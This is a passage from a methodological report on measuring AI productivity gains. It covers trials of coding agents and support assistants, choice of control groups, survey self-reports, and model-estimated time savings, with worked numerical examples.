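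The support is thin, though, because TFD tried different ways of dividing the tasks, favoured one that showed a large contrast, and gave no margins of error. Tasks where AI could save an hour also tend to be long, and AI may simply help more with long tasks.

TFD then guessed what the trial might have shown if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the biggest gainers in the data. The developer with the highest estimated gain saved 25%, and the difference between the two kinds of task was 7 points. With these rounded figures, the calculation is roughly

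- missing tasks only: (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5%
- missing developers and tasks: (25 + 32) / 2 = 28.5%

The average of the two is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports. TFD uses inputs chosen to favour a large gain and does not present 20% as a best guess. The gain could also be higher than 20%. Developers may have kept back tasks with much larger savings, such as one that falls from 20 hours to two (a 90% saving), and adjusting the submitted tasks cannot show how many.

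Only some of the trial's other faults fit METR's argument. Developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished would have been too easy for a fair comparison, making AI look less useful.

Timing errors could bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction. By late 2025, developers often ran an agent on one task while they worked on another. For a task that takes 50 minutes by hand, a developer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions and 10 minutes checking the result, and fix a different bug during the 40 minutes in between. If she records only the 20 minutes, AI appears to have cut the time by 60%, but if she records the full hour, it appears to have made the task 20% slower.

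Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Others had started choosing different tasks to suit the agents, so an hour saved on a task may not be worth an hour of their former work. METR considered these problems less serious than the missing tasks and people. Its argument about the direction of the bias is plausible, but neither 4% nor 18% is a guaranteed minimum, since the margins of error still allow for a slowdown. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown.

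### Policing the control group

Secret use of AI can ruin a comparison, as can refusal to work without it. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025, while METR was preparing its second trial, described other remedies for contamination besides restricted laptops and an amnesty for admitted use. Researchers can monitor whether the control group uses chatbots and remove anyone who breaks the rules. They can also schedule the two groups at different times or recruit people who are unlikely to meet. Several practitioners wanted researchers to reward people for following the rules rather than rely on catching those who break them.

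Removing control-group workers who admit to using AI, or whom monitoring catches, can bias the result more than leaving them in. Suppose each group has 100 workers, of whom 80 produce ten units a day unaided and 20 produce eight. The assistant raises everyone's output by 10%. The 20 slower workers in the control group secretly use an equally good chatbot and admit it at the end. The trial would then estimate a gain of about 8% if they are left in, and about 6% if they are removed.

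| | Group with the assistant | Control group | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 10.56 | 9.60 | 10% |
| Researchers keep the 20 cheats | 10.56 | 9.76 | 8.2% |
| Researchers drop the 20 cheats | 10.56 | 10.00 | 5.6% |

Dropping the control workers who admitted using AI understates the gain, because it compares strong workers with a group that still includes weak ones. If the strongest workers had cheated instead, dropping them would have exaggerated the gain. An amnesty is most useful for measuring cheating, so it is better to keep everyone and use the admissions to estimate the effect of AI use. Dividing the 0.80-unit gap between the groups by the 80-percentage-point difference in use gives a gain of one unit, which is 10% of what the 80 honest workers produce unaided.

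None of these measures brings back people who declined to join. Stricter rules could easily drive more people away, since a developer who hates giving up AI for half her tasks is unlikely to accept a locked-down laptop as well. Relaxing the rules to keep her increases contamination.

### What METR might do instead

METR listed six other ways to study how much AI helps developers. Each avoids some of the trouble at a cost.

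| Design | What it improves | What it can no longer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps better paid | More people may accept working without AI | Whether gains fade or grow over months |
| Assigning AI to developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | The gains of people who refuse to give up AI altogether |
| Set tasks | Developers can't choose which tasks to submit | Gains on the developers' own mix of work |
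| Questionnaires and time diaries | Nobody has to stop using AI | Gains that workers misjudge |
| Records of everyday AI use | Nobody has to change how they work | How long the same work takes without AI |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human control group | How much an agent helps a person |

METR thought that randomizing AI access by developer rather than by task would increase refusals, since a volunteer could be assigned to work without AI for the whole trial. This design would also lose the precision of comparing each developer with herself.

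METR has since begun studying records of everyday use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Such records can show what people ask an agent to do and how often it gets stuck, but not how many hours people would have spent on the same job without it.

### Giving AI to people who had not yet adopted it

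Workers refused because they were asked to give up AI. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people who don't use a tool yet, giving it to some of them by lottery and letting the rest do as they like. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) describes a trial of this kind with researchers in economics, political science, sociology and similar fields. The tool was Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs analysis code from instructions typed into a command line, a text window for controlling a computer.

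The trial began in March 2026 in the United States and Canada. Of 1,208 eligible social scientists, the researchers separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents regularly. They randomly assigned the other 960, offering 400 two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code, and placing 560 in the control group. Faisal (2026) put the value of the offer at about $200 in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*. The control group knew about the offer because MIT's recruitment notice had said that half the participants would be offered Claude Code and the others would be paid for taking part, and some may have felt they got the worse deal.

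The Korean journalist 송태섭 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, gives the fullest account of the trial's design and funding. The researchers assigned whole departments at random, which should limit spillover between colleagues. They also registered their outcomes and analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering result. MIT's Sloan School of Management paid for the study. Anthropic supplied the accounts and the AI usage for the analysis, but no money. One of the three researchers works for Anthropic, and another took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT.

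Six months later the two groups looked like this:

| | Offered Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the final survey | 82% | 79% |
| Regularly used a coding agent | 46% | 27% |
| Used AI to clean data | 34% | 25% |
| Used AI for analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Used AI to check that results hold under other assumptions | 39% | 28% |
| Paid for Claude Max themselves | 31% | 14% |

The researchers chose people who were not regular users of coding agents, but within half a year more than a quarter of the control group had become regular users. The trial therefore compares getting an agent early and free with finding one for oneself, rather than with having none.

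Social scientists who were offered Claude Code reported starting 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they posted online, submitted to journals or resubmitted only 3.5% more papers (confidence interval −6.4% to +14.5%). A version of Claude graded the papers and found almost no difference in quality between the groups.

The trial does not support the common summary of its results, "more projects, no more papers". The confidence interval for papers just includes a 14% rise, so papers may have increased as much as projects did. Six months is also short for academic work, and many projects begun in the spring would not be ready to submit by the autumn. The 14% rise in projects was self-reported by participants who knew which group they were in. Someone given $200 of free software may be more willing to count a weekend's tinkering as a new project, whereas posted or submitted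 papers are harder to overcount.

Low take-up adds to the uncertainty. If the difference in regular use had been 19 points throughout, the estimated effect of use would rise from 14% to 74%, and the range for papers would become −34% to +76%. These figures are probably too extreme, because more of the first group may have used the agent while it was free, and occasional use may have helped too. But they show that the trial provides little information about the output of a social scientist who uses an agent every week.

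Faster coding might also fail to produce more papers because coding was not the main constraint. According to 송태섭, 56% of those who did not use agents said that obtaining data was at least a moderate constraint on their work, compared with 49% for writing and 34% for data cleaning and coding. Among the people who were offered Claude Code, 55% found coding faster or easier, but just 6% said they had more time to think or write. In an unplanned analysis, those in the group who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial produced 23.6% more papers. That fits the explanation, but researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a large gain.

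The social-science trial's main weakness is that it excluded from the start people who had already adopted agents. Those 248 people started 24% more projects than the control group and posted or submitted 27% more papers, but they chose the tool themselves and may have been more productive all along. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the report on the opening survey, reports that agent use ranged from 39% among economists to 6% or less in public health, education and communication, and was twice as common among people with typically male names as among those with typically female ones. Excluding adopters therefore removed many economists and many of the most enthusiastic users. METR's trial also lost its keenest AI users, because they would not give AI up.

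By October, regular use among surveyed social scientists outside the group with free access had doubled from 20% to 40%, so a repeat of the trial would have to recruit from a smaller and less typical group.

### Firms that adopted AI at different times

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers made too little use of companies' phased rollouts, which create a comparison without asking anyone to stop using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using the staggered-rollout method from the customer-support study. The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

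Chen and Stratton estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

| Change after a firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work items and whole projects | no clear change | no clear change |

Among the figures for assistants, only the rise in commits was clearly more than chance. All three for agents were.

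Firms record finished work in Jira, a program where a team closes an item once its code is in use. With agents, the number of closed items rose slightly, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Bigger items could have hidden a gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to complete each item. The average predicted time did not change.

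They think the extra code piled up at review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of the code back for revision. A trial that randomized individual developers and counted pull requests would have missed this extra work because it falls on reviewers. Measuring the whole firm's output takes it into account.

Chen and Stratton defend the parallel-trends assumption by arguing that firms differ mainly in how long their security checks, legal approval and pilots take, and that this has little to do with how fast the firms are growing. But some firms might buy agents during a wider reorganization that also changes how much they ship.

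Studies that compare firms that have adopted an agent with firms that have not yet done so cannot measure how much the agent helps the person who uses it, because they count a whole firm as having adopted even if many of its engineers never open the tool. Engineers at firms without an official tool might also have been using their own accounts. The method also needs firms that have not yet adopted an agent, and these are becoming scarce.

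### Microsoft's command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, let them choose whether to try one, and recorded who used them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who started in the week of 5 January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have (credible interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

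The researchers did not assign the agents at random, so they built a comparison from engineers who never used either agent. They divided these engineers into ten groups and used 461 days of earlier records to estimate how the adopters' output rose and fell with each group's. They then used the groups' output after 5 January to predict what the adopters would have done without agents. In a simplified example with invented numbers, adopters used to merge 1.2 pull requests for every one that the other engineers merged. If the others merge 0.50 a day after the rollout, the prediction for adopters is 0.60. If adopters actually merge 0.744, the gain is 24%.

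As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues applied their method to a made-up rollout date, 6 October 2025. The estimated change was −1.1%, with a range from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the method did not produce a false gain. The gain after the actual rollout fell from 29% in February to 20% in March and April, but chance could explain the fall, so it is not a clear sign of a novelty effect.

The check cannot rule out a bias that began in January. As in the Cursor study, some engineers may have started using an agent because they were beginning a big feature. Others may have ended up in the comparison group because they had moved into planning or management, where they wrote little code and had less reason to try an agent. Both patterns would make the agents look better than they are.

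Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents, which removes lasting differences between people. Compared with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days and 50% more when they used one on at least five. But people open a coding tool more often when they have more code to write, so the researchers treat these figures as associations, not effects. In a similar comparison, the increase was 25% for Copilot CLI and 11% for Claude Code. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and their survey of engineers did not explain the gap between the two tools.

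This design keeps the enthusiasts whom METR and the social-science trial lost, but it cannot separate the agent's effect from engineers' reasons for adopting it. It also measures output only up to merged code, and the gains Chen and Stratton found disappeared at the next stage. Microsoft's engineers had been able to use older versions of GitHub Copilot in their editors for several years, so the 24% is a gain over work with those tools available. The study has no group without access to them.

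## What the comparison group should have

Peng and colleagues found a 55.8% time saving in 2022 compared with working without AI, while the 24% gain at Microsoft in 2026 was compared with working with a Copilot that could already complete code, answer questions and make changes as an agent.

The baseline moved gradually between the two. In their 2025 Cursor study, He and colleagues described the comparison projects as current practice, probably a mix of human-written code and code from earlier AI tools.

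When the baseline moves, the same tool produces a different gain. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, and each of four successive tools cuts the remaining time by 15%, to 51, 43, 37 and finally 31 minutes. A trial of the fourth tool could report any of these savings:

| What the control group has | Control group's time | Time saved by the fourth tool |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes | 48% |
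| The first tool | 51 minutes | 39% |
| The second tool | 43 minutes | 28% |
| The third tool | 37 minutes | 15% |

A company that tests each new tool only against the one before could see a series of 15% gains and may not notice that the task now takes half as long as it did at the start. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

### Five baselines for one tool

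Suppose the invented support team decides whether refund requests meet company policy, and an expert later checks 100 decisions. Agents working alone get 60 right, the AI alone gets 75, and agents who see the AI's answer before deciding get 72. The table adds invented scores for agents with a searchable policy manual, agents with last year's AI model, and agents who can ask a colleague.

| Baseline | Right out of 100 | Difference when agents have the new AI (72) | What the company learns |
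|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | +12 | What AI is worth in total |
| The usual tools | 64 | +8 | What the AI adds to the manual |
| The previous model | 70 | +2 | Whether to upgrade |
| Help from a colleague | 67 | +5 | Whether AI can replace a second opinion |
| The AI alone | 75 | −3 | Whether the agents improve the AI's answers |

Agents using the tool score 12 points higher than agents working alone, but 3 points lower than the AI alone. They score lower than the AI when they spoil more of its answers than they fix. Suppose the AI gets 75 of 100 cases right, and the agents overrule it on 9 of those and correct it on 6 of the 25 it got wrong. Their score is 75 − 9 + 6 = 72.

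The combination could do much better. If the agents and the AI made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong in only 10 of 100 cases (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10), so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in the other 90.

If the AI scores 75 alone and 72 with the agents, that is not enough reason to remove the agents, because some mistakes are more expensive than others. If each of the six errors the agents fix would have cost the company $500, and each of the nine they introduce costs $20, the agents save $3,000 and lose $180. The law may also require a person to make the decision.

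The Procter & Gamble experiment compared AI with a colleague. Few trials do this, but the comparison is useful to a manager who could hire someone instead. To be fair, it has to count the colleague's time as a cost.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Many experiments have compared the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

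People with AI did better than people alone, with g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). A typical result from the combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results.

The averages cover two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance above both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

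| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People who can't identify fake reviews, for example, can't easily tell when the AI has misjudged one.

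The type of task also mattered. For decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). For creation, such as writing a text or making an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but this figure comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). The evidence for a difference between the two types of task was stronger than the evidence for a gain in creation.

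The method is slightly biased against combinations because it takes the better of two measured scores as the baseline. If people and AI would both average 70, chance might produce measured scores of 68 and 72, and the combination would have to beat 72. With 50 scores on each side, this raises the baseline by at most about 0.08 standard deviations. That is about a third of the average shortfall of 0.23, so the bias matters but does not explain the whole shortfall.

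Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The same researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 comparisons could test this second result, because most experiments had not measured the AI alone.

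AI agents might misread papers, so a second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which suggests that the 0.53 estimate may be too high.

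When people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination did better against both baselines than when they worked on the same part. This comparison is between studies that differed in many other ways, so it is a reason to run experiments on dividing work but does not prove that dividing it helps. The larger shortfall for generative AI (−0.35 against −0.23) could be due to chance. But if people mostly lower the score when the AI is better than they are, the shortfall should appear in more jobs as models improve.

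### Trials that assign workers to a model

Researchers can hide from workers which model is behind a chatbot by giving everyone the same website, connecting each account to a randomly chosen model and removing the model's name. Because all the workers know they have AI, their enthusiasm, worry and sense of being watched should be similar whichever model they have, and should largely cancel out when researchers compare models. A drug trial that compares a new pill with an older one, instead of a placebo, works the same way.

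Disguising the model doesn't always work, since workers may recognise its style or notice that it keeps making mistakes. It also cannot blind a control group without AI, whose members know they don't have it.

Merali ran two trials that randomly assigned professionals to one of 13 models or to no AI. The first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), recruited 300 translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one translation without AI, to measure skill, and then five more of about ten minutes each. Translators with any model took 31% less time than those without one.

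Merali estimated the gain from a better model by comparing translators who used models trained with different amounts of computing power. For each tenfold increase, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades were 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slow on the unaided task saved 21% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 5% for those who had been fast.

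Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a second paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment with over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Their tasks took about 26 minutes, and a grade of 5 or more out of 7 doubled the $15 fee. This time Merali related the logarithm of task time to the month of each model's release. The estimate was a fall of 0.0069 per month, so over a year:

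1 − e^(−0.0069 × 12) ≈ 0.08

A model released a year later therefore saved about 8% of the time.

This 8% probably mixes two baselines. Merali entered the people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Suppose every model cut a 25-minute task to 20 minutes. A line fitted through the control group at month zero and the models at later months would still slope downwards, even though no model was better than any other. Part of the 8% may therefore be the gain from having any AI at all. When Merali used computing power instead of release dates, each tenfold increase went with about 6% less time, which chance could easily explain.

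The quality results resemble the refund example. For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had graders score the models' unedited answers.

| Baseline | Average grade out of 7 | Difference for people with AI (about 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 | +0.8 |
| People with a weaker model | about 4.3 | about 0 |
| The strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

A better model produced better answers on its own, but people who used it handed in work of the same quality as people who used a weaker one. People improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. They may not have recognised that the model's draft was better than their own version. Graders who like fluent prose might also have scored the unedited answers too generously.

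These were mostly creation tasks, so the results are evidence against the idea that people reliably add something to AI on such tasks. The translators' grades did rise with better models, so the ceiling does not apply to every kind of work. In both trials, people practised with their assigned model before the real tasks. This made the groups more equally prepared, but it also let people judge how good their model was, even if they didn't know its name.

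### Upgrades in ordinary use

Software companies routinely randomize upgrades among their users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft does this. For each test, Microsoft randomly selects a small fraction of the people who use VS Code, a code editor, and splits them between the model in production and a candidate to replace it. Everything else stays the same during the test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. Both groups see suggestions in the usual place, so they have little to react to besides the suggestions themselves.

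In one test, a model that replaced two older ones displayed its suggestions 6.8% sooner, with no clear drop in how many suggestions programmers accepted or how much of the accepted code they kept. This met Microsoft's goal of a simpler system of equal quality, though the model's developers point out that there could still have been a drop. They measured whether accepted code survived for 30 seconds or five minutes, but not whether anyone finished more work.

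The researchers did not multiply the gains from successive upgrades, because each test had its own users, dates and control condition. They also never compared the final system directly with the original, so the total improvement is unknown. The series of 15% gains in the first table is based on the assumption that such gains can be combined.

On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to compare the finished work of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with that of 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

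Developers did not choose when to lose access to the model, so this comparison avoids much of the selection effect in ordinary comparisons of users. With Fable 5 available, the share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed developers through five ordinary upgrades, after which the share fell by 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

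The share of pull requests merged within seven days could rise by at most 5.5 points, because developers had already merged 94.5% that quickly in the week before an upgrade. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the change had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually with no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore showed only that the developer was satisfied with the change, not whether it was large or difficult, or how long it had taken.

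The number of merged pull requests is a better measure here because it has no ceiling. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who kept their old model (−4.9% to +10.2%). This is consistent with Merali. If a year of progress saves 8% of the time, an upgrade after four months saves a little under 3%, which is too small for Hua's study to distinguish from zero. A company that wants to detect the effect of a single upgrade needs a very large trial, or tasks that it can time precisely.

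### When the AI comes with other changes

Even when a trial assigns AI by lottery, the group that gets AI may also get training, a new screen or a different way of working. The difference between the groups is then the effect of all these changes together, not of AI alone.

Microsoft tested a small interface change while keeping the model fixed: Copilot stopped showing a suggestion again after a developer had ignored it. This reduced the number of suggestions that developers dismissed by 22.4%. In another test, a new model combined with several interface changes reduced dismissals by 10.1%, though this could have been due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Because that test changed the model and the interface together, we can't tell how much of the 10.1% reduction, if any, came from the model.

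In Alibaba's 2024 trial of an AI that answered customers by itself, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, workers in the AI group also got a new job supervising the AI. For chats that the AI could handle, their pay depended only on the number of chats, while other chats still carried a quality bonus. Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the AI was allowed to handle. The AI, the late handovers and workers' divided attention could each have contributed.

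Ratings for those chats alone would also have misrepresented overall quality. Those chats made up less than 10% of the total, and service improved in the supervisors' other chats because the supervisors switched away from them less often. Across all chats, quality did not clearly change. The trial had no group in which the AI worked unsupervised, so it can't show how much the supervisors added.

To separate the parts of a bundle, researchers can add a group that gets everything except the AI. Suppose a new assistant comes with a redesigned ticket screen:

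| Group | Tickets per hour |
|---|---|
| Old screen, no AI | 2.00 |
| New screen, AI switched off | 2.08 |
| New screen, AI switched on | 2.24 |

The result is 2.00 with neither the new screen nor the AI, 2.08 with the new screen alone, and 2.24 with both. The screen therefore adds 4%, the AI adds 7.7% on top of the screen, and the two together add 12%. A trial that compared only the group with neither and the group with both would make the AI's effect look like 12%.

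Comparing an AI tool with a switched-off version of it works only if the switched-off version is a reasonable tool in its own right. If the new screen has a large empty panel where the AI's answers should be, the group using it without the AI may work more slowly than it did on the old screen, which would make the AI look better than it is. Ni and colleagues' trial of a support assistant mostly avoided this problem because the agents with the assistant had the same tools as the control group, plus a message box with the AI's suggestions.

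If the AI group gets training, researchers can give the control group an equally long session on its existing tools, so that both groups get the same break from work and the same attention. Or they can randomize the training too, as in the consulting trial where some people with GPT-4 got an introduction to prompting and others did not.

The model may also change during a long trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that the same model refused many more requests after an update. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model's version for the whole trial, and treats a result as evidence about one configuration of model, prompts and interface rather than about AI in general.

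Measuring a bundle is the right choice for a company that plans to introduce the whole bundle. An employer who will always train staff on a new assistant has little need to know its effect on untrained staff. But the company would be wrong to credit the model with the entire gain and expect the same gain from the model alone, or from a competitor's model on the old screen.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

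The control group should have whatever workers will have if the company decides against the change.

- **Buy:** The control group keeps the tools that workers use today, including any chatbots they already use on their own accounts. A control group without AI would overstate the gain for most companies in 2026, because few of them would go without AI if they didn't buy the new tool.
- **Upgrade:** The control group keeps the current model, on the same screen and with the same training, and nobody sees which model they have. Researchers should time the work or grade it, because a measure that is already near its maximum can't show an improvement.
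- **Automate:** The company compares the AI alone with its current way of working, which may be people with AI. It has to include the cases that the AI hands back to people and the cost of each kind of mistake.

In the refund example, a company whose agents work unaided would get 15 more decisions right out of 100 by letting the AI decide alone. A company whose agents already use the AI would get only 3 more right, and it would lose the agents who catch the $500 mistakes.

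## Claims made without a comparison group

Most employers never set up groups like those in the refund example. They ask staff how much time an assistant saves, or count the tasks it finishes, and publish the number. Instead of a control group, they use someone's estimate of how the work would have gone without the assistant, or make no comparison at all.

| Evidence | Result | What stands in for the control group |
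|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers, 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value | Each worker's guess about working without AI |
| Government pilot of an office assistant, 2024 | 26 minutes saved a day | Each user's guess about the same day without the assistant |
| Estimate from chat logs, 2025 | 80% less time | An AI model's guess about how long a professional would need |
| Success rate of AI agents, October 2026 | 46% of tasks finished unaided | Nothing |

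### Asking the people who use it

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three different ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

A worker can honestly report both a large gain in speed and a much smaller gain in value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual 40 hours of experiments in 30 hours and spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have built the dashboards by hand, and if they are worth only as much to her project as 16 hours of experiments, the value of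 her week has risen from 40 to 56 hours' worth of experiments, or 1.4 times. METR thinks companies usually want to know about value, while respondents tend to think about speed.

People found the value questions hard. For one, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated what fraction of last month's value they would have produced that month without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should have answered "half" to the second question, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

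METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in METR's first trial and may have corrected for it, perhaps too much. Their tasks may also suit AI less. If they did correct for the gap, the answers depend partly on what people have read about AI.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 workers, and 100 enthusiasts have a gain of 2 times while the other 900 have a gain of 1.1 times, for an average of 1.19 times. If eight enthusiasts and twelve of the others reply, the response rate is 2% and the average reported gain is 1.46 times, even though all 20 told the truth.

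Some surveys ask what people would give up to keep AI, on the theory that a sacrifice is harder to exaggerate. The median respondent to METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median of 101 people surveyed at OpenAI would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Neither group actually had to give anything up. METR suggests that a future survey should actually take AI away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability. The survey would then contain a small trial, because chance would decide who works without AI.

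Companies also use staff surveys to judge risk. Anthropic cited one in a February 2026 report that covered, among other topics, how much its models speed up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Government pilots of office assistants usually rely on users' own estimates of the time they save. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Ministers announced this as nearly two weeks a year. The arithmetic is correct (26 minutes over 225 working days is about 13 days of seven and a half hours), but the claim depends on people having judged the minutes correctly, the saving lasting beyond the first three months,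 and the time being spent on something useful.

The licence lottery for the same product gives a rough check on the civil servants' self-reports. Lottery winners spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, while the civil servants' reported savings come to about 2.2 hours a week across all their work, so the self-reports are not absurd. But the winners did not clearly finish more documents, and a survey about minutes saved would not have shown this.

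### Letting a model do the estimating

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) replaced the worker's guess with a model's. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations that people had held with it, and estimate for each task how long a professional would need without AI and how long the user had taken with it. The saving is

1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

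Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using AI saved about 80% of that time. Its estimates of the saving for individual tasks ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

Anthropic first tested the method by rewording the instructions. Claude's estimates barely changed order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that they are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate. Anthropic then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. The rank correlation between estimated and recorded time was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though the developers knew the code and Claude had only a short description.

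A rank correlation measures whether someone puts tasks in the right order, and an estimator who doubled every time would score just as well. Claude did tend to overestimate, especially for short tasks. If it overestimates the unaided time but gets the other right, the saving comes out too large. The method also leaves out work outside the chat. Suppose Claude compares 18 minutes of conversation with 90 minutes of unaided work:

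- Claude's estimate: 1 − 18/90 = 80%
- The unaided task really takes 60 minutes: 1 − 18/60 = 70%
- The user also spends 20 minutes checking the answer: 1 − 38/60 = 37%

Anthropic acknowledges that unrecorded work probably makes its figures too high, and that trials have typically found smaller savings. It lists trial savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as one slowdown. The gap between Anthropic's figures and the trials' is larger than this list suggests, because the 26% from the licence lotteries was a rise in output, equivalent to only about 21% less time per task.

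The error also affects larger claims based on the estimates. Anthropic used them to calculate that universal use of current AI over ten years would add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity. The calculation adds up the logarithms of the gains on each task, so if every saving shrank from 80% to 37%, the 1.8% would fall to about 0.5%.

METR (2026) used the same ratio on records of coding agents and ran into another difficulty. An advanced user may have one agent start others, and the messages the first agent writes can look as if a person typed them. An analyst could then credit the person with work the agent did. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

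### Counting finished tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measures how often AI agents finish tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

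These figures have no control group because they don't measure what the agent saves its user. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task. Writing instructions for the agent takes 20 minutes, checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails she starts again by hand. Her expected time is

- 46% success: 50 + 0.54 × 180 = 147 minutes, a saving of 18%
- 23% success: 50 + 0.77 × 180 = 189 minutes, a loss of 5%

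In this example, doubling the success rate turned a small loss into a gain, but the gain is much smaller than 46%. It would disappear if she needed an hour and a half to write the instructions and check the work, and it would grow if she could pick up where a failed attempt stopped. OpenAI's success rate would be the same in all these cases.

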